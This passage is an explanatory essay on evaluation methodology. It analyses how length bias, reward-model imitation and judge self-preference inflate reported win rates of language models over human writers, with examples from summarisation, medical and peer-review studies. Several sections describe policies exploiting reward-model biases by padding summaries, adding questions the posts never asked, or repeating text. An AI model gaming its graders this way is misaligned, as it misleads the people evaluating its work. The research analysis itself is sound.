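More labels from the judge raised win rates much further. With Skywork as both labeller and judge, Qwen2.5 1.5B trained with Dr.GRPO won 66.9% of comparisons when the reward model was trained on one labelled pair per post, and 94.5% with five pairs per post. The highest figure in the paper is 96.9%, for SignCert-PO with twenty pairs per post. These larger experiments were single runs. The policy's size and the posts it summarised stayed the same, so the gain of almost 28 points under Dr.GRPO came mainly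 from a reward model that copied Skywork more accurately. A more accurate copy should help the policy write better summaries, since Skywork's scores do depend on quality. But it should also help the policy produce whatever else Skywork scores highly, and the win rate can't separate the two effects.

Ono and colleagues also had two other judges, GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemma 3 27B, compare summaries from the same trained Pythia 1B models with the posters' own. Gemma is not related to any other model in the experiment.

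| Judge | Dr.GRPO | SignCert-PO | Gap on the score scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (supplied the labels) | 21.0% | 60.0% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 28.6% | 78.5% | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.3% | 43.7% | 1.6 |

SignCert-PO does much better than Dr.GRPO under all three judges, and by similar amounts, so the paper's claim about training methods holds up well. The model beats the Reddit posters under two of the judges but loses to them under the unrelated one.

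Familiarity with the training labels can't explain all of this, because GPT-4.1 Nano rated this model most favorably and had not supplied labels for it. Judges also differ in how they rate Reddit users' writing in general. GPT-4.1 Nano also produced the 91.2% figure, and the paper reports no other judge's result for that model. If Gemma were harsher on it by the same amount on the score scale as it was on Pythia, the 91.2% would fall to about 69%. This is only an illustration, because a larger model probably writes fewer of the fragments that might have lowered Gemma's ratings.

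### How a taste for length grows

Writing longer summaries is one of the easiest ways for a policy to score higher. In the 2020 study, labelers choosing between two summaries from the same 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model picked the longer one 57% of the time. The reward model trained on their choices picked the longer one 60% of the time, a small difference that reinforcement learning can exploit on every post.

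Stiennon and colleagues also had the reward models compare summaries with versions that labelers had edited to improve them, and these comparisons showed the bias more clearly. When the edit made a summary longer, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 89% of the time, almost exactly as often as people did. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time, so it rejected many cuts that people liked. (The detailed results in the paper's appendix give 76.2% and 66.0%, still a gap of 10 points.)

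Repetition could also fool the reward model. The researchers had reward models compare a post's title, used as a summary, with the same title written twice. The larger model preferred the doubled title about 42% of the time, although the second copy adds nothing. The smaller one did so only 15% of the time, so a larger reward model isn't always harder to fool.

The policies learned to write more than the people they first imitated. OpenAI's feedback models wrote longer summaries than the posters did, within the 48-token limit. In the Google study, summaries averaged 161 characters for the RLHF model and 164 for the RLAIF model, compared with 132 for the supervised model. Lee and colleagues noticed that several RLAIF summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" although the posts had not asked that. Like the "pls halp" of 2020, this question adds length and resembles what many Reddit posts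 ask.

### GPT-4's taste for length

Rafailov and colleagues found that when they asked GPT-4 only which summary better covered the important information, it preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. They wrote a second prompt that also asked which summary was more concise. To choose between the prompts, they had people and GPT-4 compare three sets of summaries with those of the PPO model at its best setting. The table gives the share of comparisons each set won against PPO.

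| Summaries compared with PPO | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Supervised model | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO with much more random word choice | 13% | 12% | 17% |

DPO narrowly lost until a few words about concision were added to GPT-4's judging prompt, and then it narrowly won. The concise prompt was closer to people's verdicts on the first two sets, so the researchers used it for their main results. On individual DPO comparisons, GPT-4 with this prompt agreed with people 67% of the time, and people agreed with one another 65% of the time.

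That is reasonable evidence that DPO is at least as good as PPO. It is weaker evidence for the 61%, because the human check only compared models with each other, not DPO's summaries with the posters'. Even with the better prompt, GPT-4 rated the supervised model 11 points lower than people did. The supervised model imitates the posters, so GPT-4 may have underrated the posters' summaries too.

DPO's advantage over human writing disappeared on news. Rafailov and colleagues gave the Reddit-trained models articles from CNN/DailyMail, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the published highlights only 36% of the time, and PPO's only 26%. A model that beats Reddit posters 61% of the time can therefore still lose heavily to another kind of weak human reference.

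Length may be part of the reason here too, this time by lowering the model's win rate. In 2020, OpenAI's Reddit-trained model wrote news summaries averaging 175 characters, while the highlights averaged 314. The DPO model had also learned from short Reddit summaries, so it probably wrote too little for a news article. This is a guess, because the study doesn't report the lengths.

### Estimating the result at equal length

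Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length with a logistic regression, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula by one term:

$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = (a_A - a_B) + c \ln \frac{L_A}{L_B}$$

Here $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the two summaries, $c$ measures how much extra length helps, and $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the strengths of the two sources once length is accounted for. The researchers fitted these values to their human comparisons and then set the lengths equal. This makes the last term $c \ln 1$, which is zero, so the difference in strengths alone gives the length-controlled win rate.

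For the larger feedback model, the drop from 70% to about 65% is a fall from 0.85 to 0.62 on the score scale, so length accounted for roughly a quarter of its lead over the posters. Length also accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. When the researchers grouped the feedback model's summaries by length, it beat the posters in every group. This is reassuring because it doesn't depend on the regression having the right shape.

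The Google study used a similar regression and found a larger effect. Correcting for length lowered RLAIF's win rate over the supervised model from 71% to 59%, and RLHF's from 73% to 61%. Length accounted for more than half of each lead on the score scale, although the summaries were only about 23% longer. Lee and colleagues also trained models on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and found no meaningful improvement over the supervised model after correcting for length.

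The paper doesn't give a length-controlled figure for comparisons with the Reddit posters' summaries. If those summaries were about as long as those of the supervised model that imitates them, the same correction would reduce the 80% to roughly 70%, which would still be a clear win.

The AlpacaEval leaderboard adopted a length-controlled win rate in 2024. Its regression predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

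$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in strength between the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The second is the effect of length, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences and $\phi$ is how strongly the judge responds to them. Because $\tanh$ levels off at 1, extra length stops helping in the regression once an answer is much longer than the baseline's. The third term allows for prompts that are harder for one model than the other, with $\gamma_x$ as the difficulty of prompt $x$. To get the length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval removes the length term and averages the resulting predictions over all prompts.

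Suppose the difference in strength is 0.4, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the third term is zero. On a prompt where the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is $0.8 \times 0.76$, or 0.61. The predicted win rate is $\sigma(1.01)$, or 73%. Without the length term it is $\sigma(0.4)$, or 60%.

Rafailov and colleagues controlled for length through the wording of their prompt and did not adjust the 61% statistically. That is a lead of only 0.45 on the score scale. At equal length, DPO would win 55% if length contributed as much as it did in OpenAI's study, and 48% if it contributed as much as in the Google study. The concise prompt had probably removed some of the effect already, so 48% may be too low, but the lead is small enough that length could plausibly account for all of it. DPO's lead over PPO looks more secure, since it grew when concision counted for more in GPT-4's judgments.

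The length effect matters less at 91.2%. Subtracting what length contributed in the Google study would lower that figure only to about 86%. The effect would have to be more than four times as large to explain the whole lead over the posters. GPT-4.1 Nano might respond to length more strongly than people do, and the Qwen models could write up to 63 tokens, while the posters' summaries had at most 48 (by a different tokeniser's count). Ono and colleagues don't report how long the summaries were, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, length alone is unlikely to account for a win rate this high, and most of it must come from the preferences shared by the labeller and judge and from real improvement.

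### When a longer answer is better

One objection to these corrections is that longer answers often contain more useful information. The 2020 edits support this, because the average preference rates imply that about three quarters of the labelers' improvements made the summary longer, and other people usually agreed that the longer version was better. The feedback models also gained most in coverage of important information, which takes more words. If a model wins because it mentions something the poster left out, a regression on length will count part of that win as bias.

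A length-controlled win rate therefore estimates how often the model would win if both answers had the same length and everything else followed the fitted pattern. It doesn't distinguish length added by a useful fact from length added by writing a title twice. It can also be wrong if the judge responds to length differently than the formula assumes, as Lee and colleagues point out about their own version.

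How much length should count in a response's favor depends on the task. Summaries are supposed to be short, so extra words should add something useful. Making a Reddit summary 20% longer may be worthwhile if it adds an important fact, but not if it adds a question the poster never asked. Replies in conversation can usually be longer, and length mattered less in the Google study's other tests. For helpful dialogue, controlling for length lowered RLAIF's win rate over the supervised model only from 63% to 61%. For replies to harmful requests, where raters marked each reply as harmless or harmful, controlling for length raised RLAIF's harmless rate from 88% to 91%.

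The cleanest solution is to have the model and the human writers write to the same length. Lee and colleagues suggest adding a term to the training objective that keeps all policies' summaries similarly long. The 2023 study with freelance writers used the model's prompt to match lengths, and its raters split evenly between the model and the writers.

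## Do model judges favour text written by models?

Two summaries of equal length can still differ in wording, structure and polish, and a model judge may respond to those differences in ways that people don't, in particular by favouring writing like its own. Researchers often call this self-preference, but the term can cover three effects that have different consequences for comparisons with human references.

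A model judge may favour its own answers, text by any language model over text by people, or some feature that is more common in machine text, such as smooth and predictable wording. In the last case, it would also reward a person who wrote that way. In the experiment behind the 91.2% win rate over Reddit posters, GPT-4.1 Nano, an OpenAI model, judged summaries by a Qwen model from Alibaba. A preference for its own answers therefore can't have raised that figure, but the other two preferences could have.

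Any of the three can look like a real difference in quality, and each needs a different experiment to rule that out:

| What the judge favours | Experiment that separates it from quality |
|---|---|
| Its own answers | Compare how the judge treats its own answer and another model's equally good answer |
| Machine text in general | Have people and the judge choose between the same human and machine texts |
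| A feature of machine text | Vary the feature and keep the author the same, or the reverse |

### Models that prefer their own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise 1,000 articles from each of XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then chose between its own summary and either another model's or the human reference. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the choice often depended on the order. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases when the order changed, and Llama 2 did so in 89%.

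All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over the human ones. When two models compare their summaries with each other's, bias can show even without human ratings. If both apply the same standard and GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own 30% of the time. The two shares should add up to 100%, but in the experiment they added up to more.

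This argument doesn't work for the human summaries, because their writers weren't judging anything. The human references in these two datasets are also weak, so the strongest preference Panickssery and colleagues found may have been the most justified.

### When the judge's own answer is better

On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can tell justified self-preference from bias. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems, programming exercises and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o. To measure the judges' accuracy, the researchers used only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

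Models that solved more problems chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 across the three tasks. They were also more accurate judges. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right 97% of the time.

That percentage can be high even if the judge never compares the answers. If a model has the correct answer in 95 of 100 pairs and always votes for itself, 95% of its votes are right. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other was right. Qwen2.5 72B did so 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on MMLU, and stronger models generally did so more often than weaker ones.

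So a strong model is usually right when it prefers its own answer, but it often fails to pick its opponent's answer when that one is better. Counting nearly all of its own true wins and few of its opponent's inflates its win rate more than any other pattern of errors would. The opponents here were other models, but a human expert's answer could lose in the same way if it relied on knowledge the judge lacked.

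### How much is really self-preference?

A judge that got a question wrong may simply not know the answer. It could then pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this. They took prompts on which the judge's own answer was worse than the opponent's, and replaced it with an answer from another model that was also worse than the opponent's. Their measure is the difference in how the judge treats the two:

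$$\text{self-preference} = s(\text{own worse answer}) - s(\text{another model's worse answer})$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the opponent's. A judge that cannot tell the two answers apart gives both the same probability, so the difference is zero.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, including the two just described, with 16 models and 37,448 pairs of answers. The control left only 10.4% of the self-preference that the original method measured, and about half of the experiments lost statistical significance. The effect reversed on the news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for their own worse summaries than for other models' worse summaries. These results depend on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were worse, and each is based on fewer than 200 summaries.

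The control also changes which models look biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) had compared judges' scores for their own answers with verdicts from outside models, and found that larger models tended to show less self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues reran its AlpacaEval experiment, the Qwen2.5 models followed that trend only until they applied the control:

| Judge | Vote for own worse answer | After subtracting the control |
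|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model's choices were close to random, whoever had written the answer. The largest was about twice as likely to pick a worse answer when the answer was its own (22.3%) as when another model had written it (10.4%). Larger judges made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes favoured their own answers.

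Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict does not reliably reduce the bias. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. But Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects with the control in place, and some Qwen models became more biased.

The direction of the bias also depends on the judge. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it and three showed no measurable bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest bias towards its own output, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own. Judges can also favour output from related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found positive bias in nine of 12 pairings between different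 Qwen-based models.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how different judges ranked the same medical answers, which partly controls for answer quality. Judges ranked answers from their own model higher than other judges did, even when they all scored with a rubric. The study had no physician ratings, so it couldn't establish which judge was right.

The control that Roytburg and colleagues used replaces one model's answer with another model's, so it cannot detect a general bias towards machine text. If a judge favoured all machine text over human text, both answers would get the same advantage against a human opponent, and the subtraction would remove it. A judge could therefore show no self-preference and still be unfair to human writers.

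### Is the judge responding to familiar text?

One proposed explanation for self-preference is that judges favour text they find familiar. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model would have predicted most of a text's words. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If a model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10.

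Language models write by choosing likely tokens, so their own text tends to have low perplexity for them. It may also have low perplexity for other models trained on similar data. This familiarity could explain why a judge favours its own text, and why it favours other models' text over a person's less predictable phrasing.

Two papers from 2024 support this idea. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* compared model judges with people on the same pairs of answers. Nearly all the models favoured answers with lower perplexity, several more strongly than people did. Whether the judge had written the answer didn't seem to matter. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* found the same bias in GPT-4's ratings of news summaries, compared with experts' ratings. GPT-4 also gave lower ratings when the article was unfamiliar, though it was supposed to rate only the summary.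 The experts' ratings showed no such pattern.

Later tests suggest that familiarity only partly explains judges' preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges compared answers in different languages, and the difference in perplexity between the answers had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judge's preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

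*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how judges treated their own and other models' output at similar levels of perplexity, which is lower for more familiar text. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the most familiar quarter of outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 1.03 on HealthBench. Familiarity therefore doesn't account for the bias in programming, but judges showed hardly any bias on health questions once perplexity was similar.

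### Does the judge recognise its own text?

Panickssery and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that models favour their own text because they can recognise it. By "recognise" they mean only that a model can pick out its own output, not that it has a concept of itself. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 73.5% accuracy. After further training on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reached more than 90%. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them.

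The researchers checked whether the extra training had improved the summaries, which would have justified the preference. Judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training, so the training had not improved them. The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels, and these models fitted the same line.

The correlation might also have another cause. The recognition training rewarded a model for picking its own summary out of two, and the quality test then asked it to pick one of two summaries. The model might have kept its habit of choosing its own style, without recognition playing any part in the judgment. Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't prove causation.

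Their last experiment changed only the labels. On XSum, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the labels were false. The labels had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed style altogether by having judges evaluate selections that models had made instead of prose they had written. After controlling for selection quality and each judge's severity, the researchers found no significant self-preference. But with labels added, the judges gave their own selections an average score of 5.16 when the label was true and 4.60 when it credited another author. In the medical study, however, revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias.

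Most win-rate evaluations don't tell the judge who wrote each answer, so labels can't explain their results, but judges could still recognize the author from style. In the rubric study, the self-preference ratio on programming tasks was 1.88 for outputs that judges correctly identified as their own, much higher than for those they failed to identify. But the outputs a model identifies may also be the ones most typical of it, so it is hard to tell whether it favours them because it recognizes them or because they are familiar.

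A judge can still disadvantage human writers without recognising its own text, if it favours whatever separates machine text from human text. Models can easily detect that difference, and all three models in the 2024 experiment found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own.

### Human and machine text about the same thing

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) tested for this more general preference. The study used human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Language models wrote alternatives. Other models, or sometimes the same ones, then had to recommend a product, paper or film based on the two texts. Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of text, made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what.

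People's choices are the control for quality. If the machine texts are simply better, people should favour them as often as the models do. The last column converts the difference between models and people into points on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a lead of 2.2 gives a 90% win rate:

| Text | Writer | People chose machine text | Models chose machine text | Models' extra preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
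| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 2.7 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 0.8 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 0.5 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 1.6 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | 0.0 |

Model judges favoured model-written text more strongly than people did in five of the six comparisons. For products, model judges and people disagreed about which text was better. The content there was well matched, because GPT-4 first extracted the facts from the human description and the models then wrote new descriptions from those facts. For papers, the models had the full text and were told to keep roughly to the length of the human abstract. The film texts were less closely matched, because the models had only the title and year and could include different parts of the plot.

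The true preference may be larger than the table shows. GPT-4 chose the film summary shown first 73% of the time. Laurito and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first text ends up at 50%, whatever it would otherwise prefer. The human comparison is weaker evidence because six assistants can't represent shoppers or scientists in general.

An extra preference of this size could lower the 91.2% considerably. If GPT-4.1 Nano favoured machine text on Reddit summaries as much as these judges did on film summaries, the rate would fall to about 86% without that preference. It would fall to 82% using the figure for papers and to 42% using the figure for products. Nobody has measured this preference for GPT-4.1 Nano on Reddit summaries, so the range mainly shows how much the adjustment depends on the kind of text.

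### Small judges and summaries unlike the human ones

In *AI–AI bias*, the preference varied with the kind of text. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether it also varies with how much a machine summary resembles the human one. They used nine judges of roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters and articles from the CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum datasets. To control for length, they kept only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the models to write summaries of about 100 words. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and counted a choice only if it stayed the same.

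The researchers measured resemblance with ROUGE and BLEU, which count the words and short phrases that two texts share. Few of the machine summaries overlapped much with the human ones, so the researchers also had models reword human summaries while keeping many of the long phrases. This gave them more than 94,000 judgments, covering a wide range of overlap.

None of the nine judges chose the human summary often, at any level of overlap. All but the smallest Gemma model chose the machine summary more often as the overlap fell. The judges increasingly picked whichever summary came first, or whichever came last, as the overlap rose. Mistral 7B, for example, chose the machine summary less than a quarter of the time once the average overlap score passed 0.5.

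Fang and colleagues interpret the pattern as bias, but they collected no human ratings of the summaries, so other explanations are possible. Any preference, even a correct one, would weaken as the two texts became more similar. The judges may also have been right to prefer the model summaries, because the CNN/DailyMail references are weak.

Some of the evidence points towards bias. The judges favoured machine summaries even when the writer was a Gemma model with only a billion parameters, which probably doesn't summarise most articles better than people do. The human summary rarely won, which would be surprising if the judges were responding only to quality. But the judges were small, and their prompt asked for the best summary without giving any criteria. A larger judge with clearer instructions might do better.

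### Where experts prefer the human text

The clearest evidence comes from a task on which experts prefer the human writing. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied literature reviews, which describe the existing research on a topic and suggest what to study next. They recruited 105 people with experience writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. These experts compared anonymous drafts on coverage, support for claims, structure, research suggestions and overall usefulness. On overall usefulness, the AI systems won only 23% of decisive comparisons with human drafts (208 of 904).

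The researchers then gave 500 of the comparisons to a model judge, Qwen3 235B. Both sets of verdicts produce Elo ratings for overall usefulness:

| Writer | Rating from experts | Rating from Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 2490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1286 | 2096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 | 1068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1117 | 1370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
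| Qwen3 235B | 836 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

Humans fell from first place to eighth. This change in rank is more informative than the size of the gap. Taken literally, the judge's ratings imply that GPT-5.2 would beat a human draft about 280,000 times for every loss, but 500 comparisons are too few to establish such a ratio.

Self-preference doesn't explain this result. The judge ranked its own drafts fifth, more than 1,500 points behind GPT-5.2's. It placed both Qwen systems one position higher among the AI systems than the experts did, which could be a slight family preference or chance. The judge's and experts' rankings have a correlation of 0.97 for the nine AI systems alone, but 0.64 with the humans included. (Zhao and colleagues report 0.47 for their comparison of the rankings.) The judge could evidently distinguish good machine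 reviews from poor ones, but it badly misjudged the human drafts.

A second model judge wouldn't have exposed the problem. On overall usefulness, Qwen3 235B agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2 75% of the time but with the experts only 61%. The experts agreed with one another 86% of the time, so their preference for human drafts wasn't just individual taste. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model judges share a preference for fluency and formatting, and give too little weight to whether a review's claims are supported and its suggestions original.

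The judge agreed more closely with experts when the researchers gave it examples of expert judgment: past comparisons that resembled the new one, and research gaps that human experts had identified in their drafts. Its correlation with the experts' ranking rose from 0.47 to 0.79, and judges from other model families also improved. The preference for machine text therefore isn't fixed, since better guidance can bring a judge much closer to the experts without changing its weights.

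Model judges don't always favour machine text. Those in the 2026 summarisation study preferred the human summaries. One likely reason is that a judge can check a summary against its source document. To check a literature review, it would have to know or read the papers the review cites and notice any relevant papers it leaves out. A judge that can't easily check the content probably gives more weight to polish.

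## Do human raters settle the question?

Human raters, like model judges, can overvalue polish because they often lack the time, knowledge or source material to check what they read. How reliable their ratings are therefore depends on who the raters are and the conditions they work under.

A crowd worker can tell whether an answer is clear and on topic, and can check it against a short source. A domain expert may also notice a wrong or missing claim without looking anything up. The person who asked the question knows what the answer was for, but often has trouble spotting mistakes because they asked about something they didn't know. The two groups of raters who preferred human writing in 2026 could check the content, because the crowd workers who ranked summaries had the source documents and the experts in LitReview Arena knew their topics.

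### Why polish wins when checking is hard

A reader can tell at once whether an answer is fluent and well organised, but may need ten minutes to find a false claim. Suppose one answer is polished but contains a serious error, and the other is plain and correct. Raters who notice the error pick the plain answer, and the rest pick the polished one. If 30% of raters notice the error, the polished answer wins 70% of the time.

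When most raters miss an error, adding more raters makes the verdict more consistent but less accurate. If each rater independently picks the wrong answer 70% of the time, a majority vote of three raters picks it 78% of the time, and a vote of seven picks it 87% of the time. Giving raters more time or access to the sources does help, as does choosing raters with more expertise, because more of them then notice the error.

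A single overall verdict adds to the problem, since each rater has to decide how to weigh a wrong number against a clear structure. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) gathered 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, then used automated tools to score a sample of about 5,000 pairs on nine qualities. Coherence and completeness predicted people's choices best. Factual accuracy had only a moderate influence, similar to that of fluency or the use of examples.

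This evidence is indirect. Most of the preferences come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the dataset's makers assumed that a later comment with a higher score was the better one. The tool that scored accuracy also makes mistakes, which would weaken any measured link between accuracy and preference. But the result fits how people would probably vote if they read quickly and don't look things up.

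### Doctors on Reddit

The best-known human comparison of this kind is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors answer medical questions from the public, and put them to ChatGPT. Licensed health professionals then compared the doctor's reply to each question with ChatGPT's, without being told who had written which. They preferred ChatGPT's replies in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and rated them higher for quality and empathy.

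NEJM Journal Watch points out that the doctors were anonymous volunteers with verified credentials. They were answering strangers in their spare time, without medical records, an examination or a follow-up appointment, and they didn't know that anyone would grade them on empathy. Their replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211, according to JournalFeed's *ChatGPT vs Physician Message Responses*. A 52-word reply has little room for sympathy, alternative explanations or warning signs, all of which a rater can reward.

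The gap in length is too wide to correct with the methods used for summaries. One set of replies is four times as long as the other, so a regression would have to extrapolate to estimate how the raters would have judged replies of equal length from doctors and a chatbot.

The raters' medical training was a strength because they could recognise dangerous advice. But rating overall quality doesn't require checking each claim. JournalFeed notes that the raters were the study's own authors, and none of them was a patient waiting for an answer. The study established that health professionals preferred ChatGPT's long replies to volunteers' short ones, which is a much weaker claim than the common summary that ChatGPT beats doctors.

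### Later studies with different doctors

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample, and these participants also rated the chatbot's replies higher for quality and empathy. The researchers coded the content of the replies and found that the chatbot's had more validation, more encouragement to follow up, and more emotional and biomedical information. The chatbot's replies also seemed less hurried. Some of this is useful to a patient, and a doctor with more time could have supplied it.

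Believing that a physician had written a reply also led participants to give it a higher empathy score, regardless of who actually wrote it. Chatbot replies labeled as a physician's scored highest.

Results changed when researchers changed the doctors and the questions. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* used real queries about complicated drug treatments, most of them from physicians. The answers by physicians were markedly better than ChatGPT's, and ChatGPT's were three to eight times as likely to contain factually wrong information. In *Artificial intelligence chatbot vs pathology faculty and residents*, two blinded experts scored answers to questions from a conference on planning patients' treatment:

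| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Pathology faculty | 4.75 |
| ChatGPT (January 2023) | 4.10 |
| Residents who had done some research | 3.50 |
| Residents who had not prepared | 2.87 |

The study was small, and ChatGPT's score differed significantly only from that of the unprepared residents. Still, the ranking shows that doctors could easily have won or lost against the same chatbot, depending on which doctors took part.

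These were early versions of ChatGPT, and current models are far stronger. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had much better working conditions than the Reddit volunteers. So the popular reading of the 2023 study may well be true now, but the evidence for it comes from later tests.

Researchers still compare models with the Reddit doctors. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated replies in ten areas. Gemini 2.5 Pro received more than 90% favourable ratings in nine areas, and GPT-5 did so in seven. For the physicians' forum replies, at least 45% of ratings were unfavourable in nine areas. The margin is impressive, but volunteers' forum replies are still as poor a measure of medical practice as they were in 2023.

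### Paid experts against Claude

A Harvard study from October 2026 used a much stronger human baseline. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI and human feedback on 124 draft research papers. The drafts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to read a colleague's anonymised paper in full and write at least a page and a half of constructive comments. Ten papers had two human reviews, for a total of 134.

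Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper at its highest reasoning setting under two conditions. In one, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the other, it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web, and it searched about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then judged each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

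| Who judged | What they read | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Both reviews | Preferred the AI review in 132 pairs; two had no consistent winner |
| GPT-5.5, later check | Both reviews and the paper | Preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs |
| Three former journal editors | Both reviews, for ten pairs each | Preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments |
| 74 of the papers' authors | Their own human review only | 65 rated it high or very high quality |

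The first row follows the paper's main text, but EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) notes that a figure in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134.

The experts wrote their reviews for the authors, but the authors never compared those reviews with Claude's. Their ratings show that the human reviews were good, and therefore a strong standard for Claude to be compared against, but the ratings can't show which review would have been more useful.

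The editors' verdict is the main human evidence. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) explains that the editors didn't know an AI had written one review in each pair. They preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, or 87%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 95% if the judgments are independent. The editors therefore agree with GPT-5.5 that the AI reviews won overall, but not that they won every time.

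The editors also hadn't read the papers, so they could judge which review was more thorough, better organised and more constructive, but not whether a reviewer had misread an equation. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) relays two further criticisms: the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields, and a language model generated the comparison criteria, which nobody checked against criteria written by people.

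King and Worthington tested whether Claude's advantage came only from GPT-5.5 favoring machine prose. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and, separately, compared only reviews of similar length. Claude kept its advantage both times. They also checked the claims in the no-tools reviews against the papers, and found 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of Claude's claims (5.5%) and 152 in 956 assessments of the human reviewers' claims (15.9%).

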